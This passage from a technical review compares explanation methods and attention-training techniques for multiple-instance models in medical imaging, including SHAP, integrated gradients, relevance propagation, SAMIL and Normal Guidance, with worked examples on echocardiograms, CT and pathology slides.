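where z_k is 1 if image k is in the group and 0 if it is not. KernelSHAP, a widely used version, weights the groups so that the fitted coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

The choice of groups affects the result. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* proposes MILLI, which ranks the instances by their single-image scores and uses the ranks to decide how often each one appears in a sample. The paper compared rankings with known instance labels, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most credit for the top places. For an attention model on bags of digits whose class depended on whether an 8, a 9 or both were present, the score was 0.917 with MILLI, 0.778 with single-image scores and 0.750 with attention weights. On colon tissue, where one type of cell nucleus decides the label and patches do not interact, single-image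 scores did best at 0.847, compared with 0.810 for MILLI and 0.692 for attention weights. Removing one patch at a time scored only 0.701 there, probably because more than a quarter of the patches were positive and the others made up for the missing one.

MILLI's cost grows with the number of samples times the square of the number of instances, so it is impractical for large slides.

### Integrated gradients

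Integrated gradients (IG) replaces removal with calculus. The method starts from a baseline, usually embeddings of zeros, and scales all the embeddings up together until they reach their true values. Along the way, it averages the gradient of the output with respect to each number in each embedding. For number d in the embedding of image k,

IG_kd = h_kd × ∫ ∂F(αH)/∂h_kd dα, for α from 0 to 1,

where H stands for all the embeddings of the examination. The sum over d is the value of the image, and the values of all the images add up to F(H) − F(0). In practice, the computer replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps, often a few dozen, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass through the pooling and the classifier.

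In ABMIL, every score is 0 at the baseline, so every image starts with a weight of 1/K. The weights move toward their final values as the embeddings grow. An image's IG value therefore includes its effect on the weights as well as its evidence. If the scores in the four-image example grow in proportion to α, the IG values are −0.17, +1.06, −0.16 and −0.16.

IG's weakness is its all-zero baseline. Neither this baseline nor the scaled-down examinations along the path occur in practice, so the gradients there may have little to do with how the model treats real patients. Hense and colleagues found that IG performed poorly on a transformer that predicted *TP53* mutation. In their deletion test, where lower is better, IG averaged 0.99, compared with 0.94 for a random order and 0.24 for relevance propagation. IG did much better in the group's later benchmark, so its reliability seems to depend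 on the model.

### Relevance propagation and xMIL

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer before, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. If unit i supplies the amount q_ij to unit j in the next layer, the relevance of unit i is

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_m q_mj) × R_j.

Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

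Hense and colleagues adapted LRP to bags in their xMIL framework, which replaces the hidden yes-or-no label of each instance with an evidence score that can be negative and can depend on the rest of the bag. To pass relevance through the pooling step, they treat the attention weights as constants. Entry d of image k's embedding then receives the share a_k h_kd / Σ_m a_m h_md of the relevance of entry d in the summary. With a linear classifier and no constant term, the relevance of that summary entry is c_d z_d, and the denominator is z_d, so the embedding entry receives a_k c_d h_kd. Summing over d gives the image's contribution, a_k e_k, which is the attention weight times the image evidence. LRP for the simplest ABMIL therefore requires no special software.

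LRP is more useful for transformers because it follows each image through the layers that mix the images together. It needs only one forward and one backward pass for any number of images, but programmers have to supply a suitable rule for every type of layer. LRP can also trace relevance back into the encoder. Hense and colleagues cite earlier work that used this to mark pixels within images of single blood cells. The same approach could reveal that a model relies on a text label in the corner of an ultrasound image.

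Because LRP treats the weights as constants, it does not account for how one image reduces another's weight. The table compares the methods on the four-image example.

| Image | Weight | Alone | Fall in logit if removed | LRP | IG | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | +0.10 | −0.74 | +0.06 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.225 | +3.00 | +0.70 | +0.67 | +1.06 | +1.79 |
| 3 and 4, each | 0.083 | −1.00 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.46 |

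Every method except attention ranks image 2 first, but some give image 1 a positive sign and others a negative one. Both signs are defensible, because image 1 is very weak evidence for disease but including it lowers the predicted risk. A display has to make clear whether it shows the evidence in an image or the effect of including that image.

Hense and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks with bags of handwritten digits. The first is the task with 8s and 9s. In the second, a bag is positive if it contains more distinct digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}. In the third, it is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 3 matters only if there is also a 2 or a 4. The table shows how well each method found both supporting and refuting digits, first for ABMIL and then for TransMIL. A perfect score is 1.

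| Method | 8, 9 or both | More positive digits | Consecutive digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| One image alone | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| IG | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

The performance of single-image scoring dropped most on consecutive digits, as expected, but it was still clearly better than attention. No method did very well on that task, perhaps partly because the models had not fully learned the rule, as their AUROCs of only 0.88 and 0.92 indicate.

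### Models whose prediction is a sum

Javed and colleagues changed the model so that its prediction needs no separate explanation method. If ψ is the classifier, ABMIL computes ψ(Σ_k a_k h_k). Their *additive* version classifies each weighted embedding first and then adds the results:

S = Σ_k ψ(a_k h_k).

Each term is the exact contribution of one image to the logit, even if ψ has hidden layers. If ψ is linear with no constant term, the two formulas are identical, so the additive version differs only for more complex classifiers.

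The drawback is that ψ never receives two images together. Suppose a disease requires two findings, image A shows one and image B shows the other, and both images have the same attention score. An examination with one of each has the logit ψ(A/2) + ψ(B/2), which is the average of 2ψ(A/2), the logit for two copies of A, and 2ψ(B/2), the logit for two copies of B. If the model correctly gives a negative logit when only one finding is present, it must also give a negative logit when both are. Different attention scores would loosen this constraint, because A's weight would then depend on which image comes with it.

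How much this matters depends on the task. Javed and colleagues report predictive performance similar to that of ordinary models on pathology slides. On the three digit tasks of Hense and colleagues, the additive model had AUROCs of 0.98, 0.89 and 0.77, compared with 1.00, 0.97 and 0.88 for ABMIL. The gap in the second task makes sense because a repeated digit should count only once, which is hard to achieve with a sum. The additive model's contributions also matched the correct evidence less well than LRP scores did for ABMIL. They still described the additive model exactly, but that model had learned the rules less well.

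Hense and colleagues, citing Javed and colleagues, write that the additive outputs are proportional to Shapley values. This is true if removing an image deletes its term and leaves the other terms unchanged. But when an image is actually removed, the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining images. The model in the four-image example is additive, since its classifier is linear with no constant term, yet image 1 has a contribution of +0.06 and a Shapley value of −0.30.

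The average of per-image predictions is also an exact sum, (1/K) Σ_k ψ(h_k). It cannot give an informative image more weight, but its terms are easier to interpret because an image's prediction is the same whatever else the examination contains, and only the divisor K changes. In the additive model, the weight shrinks the embedding before it reaches ψ, so the same image can produce a different output, possibly with the opposite sign, in a larger examination. On the ovarian ultrasound images, averaging the per-image probabilities ranked patients about as well as attention and was better calibrated. Where averaging performs this well, it provides each image's exact contribution without attention weights.

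### Combining attention with each image's prediction

Some pathology studies, several of which Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues list, keep the attention map and take the missing sign from a prediction for each patch. They usually multiply the patch's attention weight by its prediction. If the prediction is a logit, the product for a linear ABMIL is again the contribution a_k e_k. If it is a probability, the product is always positive, so the sign is still missing. Image 3 in the example has a weight of 0.083 and a probability of 27%, which gives +0.022. Subtracting a reference such as 50% from the probability before multiplying gives −0.019, which correctly marks the image as evidence against disease.

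Bonnaffé and colleagues kept only the heavily weighted images from prostate slides and colored them by their predictions. This method can discard the most important image. In the four-image example, a cutoff at the average weight would remove image 2. Sorting by the product and applying the cutoff afterward avoids this.

Neither kind of map is exact for a transformer, because its attention weights belong to mixed vectors and the single-image predictions do not.

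### Testing whether a selected image is unusual

An ordinary image can receive a high weight. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a heavily weighted slide patch differs from normal tissue. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the patch and normal tissue differ only by noise.

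Using the same data to choose the patch and to test it makes false findings more likely. Suppose an examination has 68 images that differ from normal ones only by noise. Each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If the images are independent, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^68, or 97%. Anyone who tested the most unusual image as if they had chosen it in advance would almost always report a false finding.

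*Selective inference* corrects for this by comparing the result only with results that would have led to the same choice. Suppose a researcher tests a measurement only if it exceeds 1.5, and its noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a value of 2.0, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.023. But about 34% of noise values above 1.5 also exceed 2.0, so the corrected p-value is 0.34.

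Hashimoto and colleagues first select the patches whose attention scores exceed a threshold set beforehand on other data. For each selected patch, they find the most similar patches in a reference set from normal slides and use the most central of these as the comparison. The test statistic is the distance between the two patches' feature vectors, divided by √2 times the standard deviation of the noise. If both patches had been fixed in advance, this statistic would follow a chi distribution. To correct for the selection, the method varies the distance and finds the values at which the model would still have selected the same patch and the same comparison. The p-value is the probability of exceeding the observed distance under the chi distribution restricted to those values.

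Choosing patches by attention favors unusual ones, which increases false findings, while choosing a similar patch for comparison makes the distance smaller, which reduces them. With an ordinary threshold on synthetic data, the second effect was stronger, and the uncorrected test found too few differences. With the threshold raised to the top 0.01% of normal scores and the comparison no longer limited to similar patches, the uncorrected test produced far more false findings than the intended 5%. The corrected test stayed close to 5% in both settings.

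They then tried the method on lymph node slides from one medical center, 30 normal and 9 with large metastases. The corrected test found a significant difference in 3.7% of the 297 patches selected from normal slides and 57.0% of the 1,962 selected from tumor slides. The other 43% of the patches from tumor slides were not measurably different from similar normal tissue. Some of them may have been healthy tissue, and others may have been tumor that the test missed. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by a factor for the number of possible choices, found a significant difference in 0% of the patches from normal slides and 11.7% of those from tumor slides.

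A difference in staining could also produce a significant result, so significance does not show that the patch contains disease. Hashimoto and colleagues used a single center partly for this reason. A significant result also does not show that the prediction depended on the patch. Because the test treats each patch separately, a slide with many highlighted patches would still produce some false findings. Unlike standard ABMIL, their model passes each score through the logistic function before the softmax, so no patch can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another.

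For ultrasound, the reference set would need healthy images of every view. Otherwise, a normal image of a rare view could appear significantly abnormal.

### Choosing a method

For ABMIL with a linear classifier, the image evidence and the contributions can be calculated exactly with very little computation, so there is little reason to approximate them. For other models, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend single-image scoring with attention-based and Mamba-based pooling, and LRP with transformers. They suggest IG where those two methods would take too much programming, because standard software includes it.

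Those recommendations come from slides with thousands of patches, where a thorough removal test is impractical. A slide with 10,000 patches has about 50 million pairs, while an echocardiogram with 68 images has 2,278, and the encoder needs to process each image only once. A hospital can therefore remove every image, every pair and every view in turn, with any aggregator. This directly measures what LRP and IG approximate, and it can also reveal images that matter only together. The caution about unfamiliar inputs still applies, especially when few images remain.

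The choice also depends on what the doctor wants to know. Scoring each image alone shows whether one clip would be enough for the diagnosis. Removing a clip, together with any other recordings of the same view, shows whether the diagnosis depends on that clip. Contributions or Shapley values suit a display that divides the predicted risk among the images. Researchers can also train a selector to find a small set of images that is sufficient on its own.

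Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues point out that evidence for a measurement such as ejection fraction is positive or negative only relative to a reference value. If the model predicts an ejection fraction of 40% for the study and 48% from one clip alone, that clip is evidence of reduced function compared with a reference of 55%, but it suggests better function than the study as a whole. They therefore train the model to predict the difference from a chosen reference, such as a clinical cutoff, and explain that difference.

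## Training the model to select relevant images

The explanation methods in the previous section do not change the model. If they show that a model relies on images irrelevant to the diagnosis, its developers have to change how it trains or which images it receives. Such a change can put the attention weights on the kind of image a doctor would choose, make the weights better at identifying images that show disease, or make the prediction depend on the chosen images. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

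### A failure on aortic stenosis

Huang and colleagues trained ABMIL to grade aortic stenosis as absent, early or significant. They used the 599 labeled echocardiograms in TMED-2, a public dataset, and split them three times into 360 for training, 119 for validation and 120 for testing. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of patients graded correctly in each group, averaged over the three groups, so guessing gives 33%.

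| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| ABMIL | 60.2% |
| Keeping one valve view, then averaging image predictions | 65.9% |
| Averaging image predictions, weighted by view relevance | 74.4% |
| SAMIL (supervised attention) | 76.2% |

The weighted average uses two image classifiers. One grades the stenosis, and the other estimates the probability that the image shows a view of the aortic valve. That probability is the image's weight. ABMIL did far worse, apparently because its attention weights didn't select relevant images well enough. In one split, the image with the ninth-highest weight had an average relevance below 0.5, so its view was more likely to be irrelevant than relevant.

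The comparison was uneven because the averaging methods could use view labels, which exist for about 40% of the images, while ABMIL had to learn to recognize the valve views from 360 severity grades. The view labels probably explain why the averaging methods did better. Averaging alone does not explain it, because Huang and colleagues could not get a model that pools embeddings by a plain mean or maximum to beat guessing.

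### Teaching attention which views matter

Their remedy, SAMIL, gives this knowledge to the attention network during training. A view classifier v assigns each image x_k a probability v(x_k) of showing the valve. A softmax turns these probabilities into target weights:

r_k = exp(v(x_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(v(x_j)/τ).

The training loss adds a penalty for attention weights a_k that differ from the targets:

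L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_k r_k log(r_k / a_k).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another and is zero when they are equal. The temperature τ sets how sharply the targets favor relevant images. With τ = 0.1, one of the values Huang and colleagues used, an image with relevance 1 gets a target 22,026 times as large as one with relevance 0. If 20 of 68 images certainly show the valve and the rest certainly do not, each of the 20 has a target of about 0.05, and the targets of the other 48 add up to about 0.0001.

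The derivative of the penalty with respect to an image's score is λ(a_k − r_k). When a valve image has a weight near zero, the ordinary loss would hardly change its score, but the penalty still raises it, with a gradient of magnitude about λr_k.

Equal targets for all clear valve images would turn the model into a view-weighted average. SAMIL therefore learns another set of weights, b_k, without view supervision, and multiplies the two:

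c_k = a_k b_k / Σ_j a_j b_j.

Multiplying softmax weights is the same as adding their scores, so b_k can give a sharp image of the valve more weight than a blurred one. It could also give an irrelevant view more weight, but canceling the targets in the example above would take a score advantage of up to 10 points.

Huang and colleagues also pretrained the model on whole studies, including 5,486 without a diagnosis. They altered the images of each study at random in two different ways and computed a summary embedding z from one version and z⁺ from the other. The pretraining loss is

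−log [exp(z·z⁺/t) / (exp(z·z⁺/t) + Σ_p exp(z·z_p⁻/t))],

where the z_p⁻ are summaries of other studies, t is a temperature, and a small extra network has projected all the summaries first. The loss is low when the two versions of a study resemble each other more than they resemble other studies. This trains the pooling step as well as the encoder. Pretraining the encoder on single images did not help.

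Supervised attention without pretraining improved on ABMIL by just over 12 points, which suggests a balanced accuracy of 72% or 73%. View-weighted averaging reached 74.4%, so SAMIL apparently needed pretraining to outperform it. With pretraining, SAMIL led by 1.8 points, or about two patients in a test set of 120. It also has fewer parameters (2.3 million versus 5.9 million) and does not need a view classifier once trained.

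On 323 patients examined at the same hospital in 2022, SAMIL and view-weighted averaging again performed similarly. SAMIL had an AUROC of 0.921 for separating significant stenosis from the other grades and 0.923 for detecting any stenosis, compared with 0.881 and 0.934 for view-weighted averaging. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Azzam and colleagues cite a 2025 successor to this work by Huang, Wessler, Hughes and a fourth researcher, which combines several types of echocardiographic data.

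SAMIL selects plausible views, with even its ninth-ranked image having an average relevance above 0.9. But the same classifier measured this relevance and supplied the training targets, so the result mainly shows that training worked as intended. The published ranking also appears to use the supervised weights a_k, while the prediction uses c_k. The check covers only the choice of view, not whether attention finds the images with visible disease.

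### Constraints without image labels

View labels cost experts' time, so other methods add general assumptions about what good weights look like. One assumption, for CT, is that neighboring slices deserve similar scores because a lesion usually extends across several of them. The smooth attention method, as *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* describes it, adds a multiple of the *Dirichlet energy* to the training loss:

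E = ½ Σ_i Σ_j A_ij (s_i − s_j)²,

where A_ij is positive for neighboring instances and 0 for all other pairs. With A_ij = 1 for neighbors, four slices with scores 0, 2, 0 and 2 have an energy of 12, while scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2 have an energy of 4. Equal scores have an energy of 0, so too strong a penalty turns attention into mean pooling.

The probabilistic version learns a mean and a variance for each score. To make a prediction, the model draws several sets of scores, computes a probability from each and averages the probabilities. The variances also show where the model is unsure how much weight to give an instance. The smooth attention pooling that Harvey and colleagues tested on CT applies the same assumption to the embeddings instead of the scores.

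*Entropy* terms address a different fault, the concentration of weight on a few images. The entropy of the weights is

H = −Σ_k a_k log a_k,

which is 0 if one image has all the weight and log K if all K images share it equally. The weights 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 and 0.083 from the earlier example have an entropy of 1.05, compared with a maximum of 1.39. Attention entropy maximization, a method for pathology slides, subtracts a multiple of H from the loss. In the example, this lowers the score of image 1 and raises the other three. Another slide method, Cluster-to-Conquer, groups similar patches and pulls the weights within each group toward equality.

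Entropy terms that spread attention across images may keep a model from ignoring a second view of the same defect, but they also give weight to images that show nothing relevant. These terms are not based on which images are relevant, so they don't guarantee that the model will select plausible views or localize defects better.

Attention can also be used to train the image evidence, as Baručić and Kybic propose in *Multiple Instance Learning* (not the 2016 survey with the same main title). Their method applies the patient-level classifier to each image and trains it on provisional labels. Every image from a healthy patient gets the label 0. If the patient has the disease, image k gets the label a_k divided by the largest weight, so the four images in the example would have labels of 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14.

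On lymph node slides, this raised the AUROC for finding cancerous patches from 0.888 to 0.923, while the slide-level AUROC stayed at about 0.88. A classifier trained on patch labels reached 0.947. The method depends on the attention weights being roughly right. In the example, it would push up the evidence of image 1, which is nearly neutral, more than the evidence of image 2. To limit such errors, Baručić and Kybic start with a very small weight on the new loss and double it after each pass through the training data until it reaches 1.

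### Pulling CT weights toward a bell curve

Normal Guidance, which Harvey and colleagues introduced in May 2026, assumes that the important slices form one block. It first computes the average slice position under the current weights, and the variance around it:

μ = Σ_j j·a_j and σ² = Σ_j j²·a_j − μ².

It then builds a bell curve with the same center and spread,

r_j ∝ exp(−(j − μ)² / (2σ²)),

rescales it to sum to 1, and adds λ Σ_j r_j log(r_j / a_j) to the loss. This is SAMIL's penalty with a different target. The target is recalculated from the model's own weights at every training step, but the gradient does not pass through it, so training moves the weights toward the curve and not the curve toward the weights.

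The earlier example of six CT slices had weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, with a bleed on slices 3 and 4. These weights give μ = 3.1 and σ² = 1.69, and targets of 0.09, 0.22, 0.31, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.03. The targets rank slice 4 above slice 2, so the AUROC for finding the bleed would rise from 0.875 to 1. But the curve contains no information about the bleed. If the bleed had been on slices 2 and 3, the same change would have lowered the AUROC from 1 to 0.875.

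In a transformer with several attention heads, each head has its own curve, so the model can attend to lesions in different parts of the scan. The table gives the AUROC for localization, then for classifying the whole scan.

| Model | Head CT | Chest CT | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.736 / 0.919 | 0.558 / 0.664 | 0.526 / 0.639 |
| ABMIL, smoothed | 0.831 / 0.925 | 0.688 / 0.671 | 0.564 / 0.648 |
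| ABMIL, Normal Guidance | 0.871 / 0.925 | 0.866 / 0.678 | 0.663 / 0.651 |
| TransMIL | 0.792 / 0.925 | 0.585 / 0.663 | 0.579 / 0.684 |
| TransMIL, smoothed | 0.823 / 0.926 | 0.654 / 0.670 | 0.582 / 0.664 |
| TransMIL, Normal Guidance per head | 0.869 / 0.926 | 0.869 / 0.662 | 0.634 / 0.677 |

With Normal Guidance, ABMIL beat the fixed bell curve centered on the middle slice by 0.021 on head scans, 0.086 on chest scans and 0.090 on abdominal scans. On chest scans, it came within 0.005 of the classifier trained on slice labels. Its localization also varied much less between data splits, with the standard deviation on chest scans falling from 0.086 to 0.005.

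On head CT, replacing the KL divergence penalty with the squared difference between weights and targets reduced localization from 0.871 to 0.834.

It is less clear that the weights respond to the disease itself. On chest scans, the guided ABMIL model located embolisms with an AUROC of 0.866 but distinguished patients with an embolism from those without one with an AUROC of only 0.678. A model that recognized the level of the large lung arteries could produce both results, because clots lodge there and every patient has these arteries. Such a model would also beat a rule based on the middle slice, since scans do not all start and end at the same height.

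The results on synthetic data are consistent with this. ABMIL scores each instance from its embedding alone, so its scores can form a smooth curve along a scan only if the embeddings contain information about slice position. In CT, the anatomy in each slice provides that information. The synthetic bags have no equivalent cue, and Normal Guidance left ABMIL's localization on them almost unchanged (0.541 compared with 0.546). It raised localization from 0.593 to 0.706 for TransMIL, which can use the order of the instances.

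A fair test would compare the weights with a fixed rule based on anatomical level. Even if anatomy explains most of the gain, the weights could still help a radiologist find the right part of the scan faster.

The separate images of an echocardiogram have no meaningful order, so neither smoothing across neighbors nor a bell curve suits them. Frames within one clip are ordered, but the heartbeat repeats, so a curve with a single peak would favor one beat even though the same moment in the next may be just as informative.

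### Removing irrelevant frames before pooling

A filter is stricter than a penalty on the weights, because a removed frame cannot affect the prediction at all. Azzam and colleagues used one in their screening model for fetal heart disease. A small network φ reads each frame's embedding h_i and scores it as cardiac, abdominal or other. The filter keeps the frame if

softmax(φ(h_i)/T)_cardiac ≥ τ.

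Here T is a temperature that calibrates the probabilities and τ is a threshold, both fitted on annotated studies held out from the filter's training. The filter and the diagnostic model share a frozen encoder, so filtering adds little computation.

On 177 test studies from the development data, the filter raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.985. Both figures may overstate how well the model detects disease. The researchers combined their own hospital data with three public datasets, and 341 of the 342 public subjects were healthy, so a model could do well partly by recognizing where a study came from. The number of frames could also indicate the source, because the hospital subjects in the pretraining data averaged about 870 frames each, while those in two of the public datasets averaged five or fewer.

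Results on an outside dataset of 767 healthy and 23 diseased cases strengthen this concern. Without the filter, the AUROC was 0.18, which means the model usually ranked healthy cases above diseased ones. It had probably learned a cue that was associated with the opposite label in the new data. With the filter, the AUROC was 0.513, about the same as guessing. It rose to 0.944 only after the researchers retrained the model with a penalty that made its study embeddings vary in the same way in both datasets. This retraining used the new studies without their labels.

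Azzam and colleagues attribute this recovery to both the filter and the penalty. Their comparison does not include a model with the penalty but without the filter, so it cannot show whether both were necessary.

Filtering guarantees that the prediction depends only on the frames that pass, but it can discard abnormal frames. This filter kept only 58% of the cardiac frames in diseased fetuses. If a defect showed in a single frame, the filter would have about a 42% chance of discarding it. With five such frames, the chance of losing all of them would be about 1% if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, since the same malformation could cause the filter to fail every time. On aortic stenosis, the filter that kept only one of the two valve views reached just 65.9%, and Huang and colleagues suspect that discarding the other view was part of the reason.

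### Learning what would change the prediction

Chraki and colleagues designed CAR-MIL to make attention reflect what supports a prediction and what opposes it. It adds a second attention network to ABMIL. The first network produces the prediction as usual, while the second learns a *counterfactual*, a small change in the attention scores that would weaken the correct answer. Both use the same encoder and classifier, so their outputs can differ only because of the attention weights.

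The loss has three parts:

L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div.

L_cls is the usual cross-entropy for the first network. With two classes, if S is the first network's logit and S′ the second's, then for a patient with the disease

L_diff = log(1 + exp(−(S − S′))),

which falls as S rises above S′. For a healthy patient the sign is reversed. L_div measures the distance between the two sets of scores, for example as the average absolute difference, and keeps the second network from making large changes.

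In the four-image example, the first network's scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and S is 0.569. Suppose the second network gives scores of 2, 0, 1 and 1. Its logit is −0.123, so the probability of disease falls from 64% to 47%. The average absolute change in score is 0.75. L_diff is 0.41, compared with 0.69 if the two logits were equal. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives +0.08 for image 1, +0.15 for image 2 and −0.11 each for images 3 and 4. These differences can be negative, unlike ordinary attention weights, and image 2 has the highest value.

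On the artificial bags of 8s and 9s, CAR-MIL raised the average score for finding supporting and refuting digits from 0.531 to 0.897. All of this gain came from the refuting digits. But single-digit scores from an ordinary ABMIL model were nearly as good (0.877) and required no new training. CAR-MIL's advantage over single-digit scores was larger in a task that depended on pairs of consecutive digits (0.846 versus 0.785).

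On pathology slides, CAR-MIL classified about as well as ABMIL or somewhat better. Its largest gains were on harder tasks, with AUROC for predicting a *TP53* mutation rising from 0.740 to 0.781 and balanced accuracy for classifying breast tissue types rising from 38.2% to 43.1%. The standard deviations were 2 to 4 points, and both results come from the better of two versions of L_div.

In a deletion test, CAR-MIL's prediction fell steadily as patches were removed, while ABMIL's did not. But the test ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the signed difference between its two sets of weights, and ABMIL's by unsigned weights. CAR-MIL's better curve may therefore reflect a better ranking rather than a more faithful model. Ranking ABMIL's patches by their image evidence would have been fairer.

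### Training a selector

Other methods add a network that selects a small set of instances, and train the model so that its prediction depends on them. *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) does this for slide patches with a transformer. A selector gives each patch a gate z_i between 0 and 1. The model then processes the slide three times: with all patches, with each embedding multiplied by z_i (the kept set), and with each embedding multiplied by 1 − z_i (the dropped set).

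If p_keep and p_drop are the probabilities of the correct class for the kept and dropped sets, the main added losses are:

- sufficiency: −log p_keep + max(τ − p_keep, 0)
- exclusion: max(p_drop − β, 0)
- budget: the average of z_i over all patches

Here τ is the confidence the model should reach using the kept patches, and β is the highest probability it may assign to the correct class using the dropped patches. Another term keeps the selected patches close together on the slide.

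On slides of two types of lung cancer, the AUROC rose from 0.969 to 0.983. The model needed only about eight of some 6,000 patches to give the correct type a probability of 90%, so the selected patches were nearly sufficient for the classification. The selector scores each patch separately, so its choice of patches cannot easily encode information about the rest of the slide.

Jung and colleagues conclude that the patches the selector dropped do not predict the correct type, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The selector kept 0.2% of the patches, and with the remaining 99.8%, the average predicted probability of the correct type was 0.000. Since there are only two classes, the average probability of the wrong type was therefore close to 1.

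Uninformative patches could not produce this result. Suppose they looked the same in both cancers and the model always gave them a 70% probability of type A. The correct type would get 70% on type A slides and 30% on type B slides, an average of 50% if both types were equally common. To be wrong nearly every time, the model must still tell the types apart, from the dropped patches or from the pattern of gaps among them. The exclusion loss seems to have taught it to reverse its answer. A loss that pulled p_drop toward the share of each class in the training data would not reward this reversal.

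*GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) uses a similar selector but no direct loss on the dropped patches. It calls a selected set *sufficient* if the prediction stays nearly the same when the model receives only that set, and *necessary* if removing the set changes the prediction substantially. It also requires the set to be *recoverable*, meaning that replacing the gradual gates with a yes-or-no choice for each patch barely changes the prediction.

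Their loss is

L = L_task + 0.1 × L_budget + 0.5 × L_ground.

L_task is the host model's ordinary loss. L_budget is max(π̄ − 0.05, 0)², where π̄ is the average gate, so it discourages selecting more than 5% of the patches. L_ground links the selection to eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation". A model trained on pathology images and text supplies an embedding of each description, and r_im measures how well patch i matches description m. The selection covers description m to the extent

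v_m = 1 − Π_i (1 − π_i r_im),

where π_i is the gate of patch i. Two fully selected patches with matches of 0.6 and 0.5 give a coverage of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each further match adds less, which discourages the selection of many patches that show the same thing.

Li and Su compared patch selections on nine slide datasets and nine host models. The table shows the average change in the performance score when the model received only the selected patches or only the remaining ones.

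| Selection | Only these patches | All but these patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

The patches with the most attention were neither fully sufficient nor very necessary, while those selected by GCE-MIL were much closer to both. In a separate experiment on breast slides, adding the budget raised necessity, measured by the damage from removing the selected patches, from 0.090 to 0.318. Everything added afterward raised it only to 0.412. Some of that damage may come from unfamiliar inputs, because a model trained with most patches suppressed has rarely been trained on slides that contain only the suppressed patches.

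Redundant evidence puts the two goals in conflict. Li and Su found that, with an ordinary ABMIL model, 73% of breast slides had at least two separate sets of eight patches that were each sufficient on their own. Neither set is necessary in such a slide, because the other would be enough. A selector can make one set necessary only by training the model to ignore the other.

Training a selector for necessity could give doctors a simpler explanation but a less reliable diagnosis. If two echo clips show the same leaking valve, a model that uses both can still make the diagnosis when one is blurred, but the selector might make the model depend on a single clip. Selecting both clips as a group would avoid this, though the selection would be larger. Neither selector has results on ultrasound here, and with only two or three images per examination there would be little to select.

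### Whether forced plausibility hides what the model uses

Training the model to attend to relevant images can hide a fault without correcting it. Suppose a scanner setting adds 2 to the evidence of every image from one clinic. Since the weights sum to 1, the setting adds 2 to the patient's logit however the model distributes them. Without attention supervision, the model might spread its weight over views that do not show the valve, and a cardiologist would see that something was wrong. Supervision would move the weight to the valve views and remove this warning, but the logit would still be 2 too high.

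SAMIL changes how the model computes its prediction as well as the attention weights it displays. In an ABMIL model with a linear classifier, an image with a weight of almost zero contributes almost nothing to the prediction, so moving weight away from irrelevant views limits what the model can use. However, SAMIL cannot control which feature of a valve image the model relies on.

A transformer gives a weaker guarantee because its earlier layers mix the slices and Normal Guidance shapes the attention only in the last layer. The attention weights could therefore form a neat curve over the slices with a bleed even if the prediction depended on other slices. Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitation model shows that training can separate attention weights from predictions.

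Forcing the weights also changes how a display of them should be read. A cardiologist who sees SAMIL highlight the valve may conclude that the model has learned where stenosis appears, when that knowledge came from a view classifier. With Normal Guidance, a healthy patient's weights can look as focused as those of a patient with a bleed.

One way to check for a hidden fault is to train a second model to attend to the wrong images, such as views that do not show the valve. If it predicts as well as the first, the diagnosis probably does not depend on what the valve views show. Another check is to replace a patient's valve images with those of a healthy patient scanned on the same machine. The predicted probability of severe stenosis should then fall. If it barely changes, the model is relying on something other than the valve, even if its attention weights look plausible.
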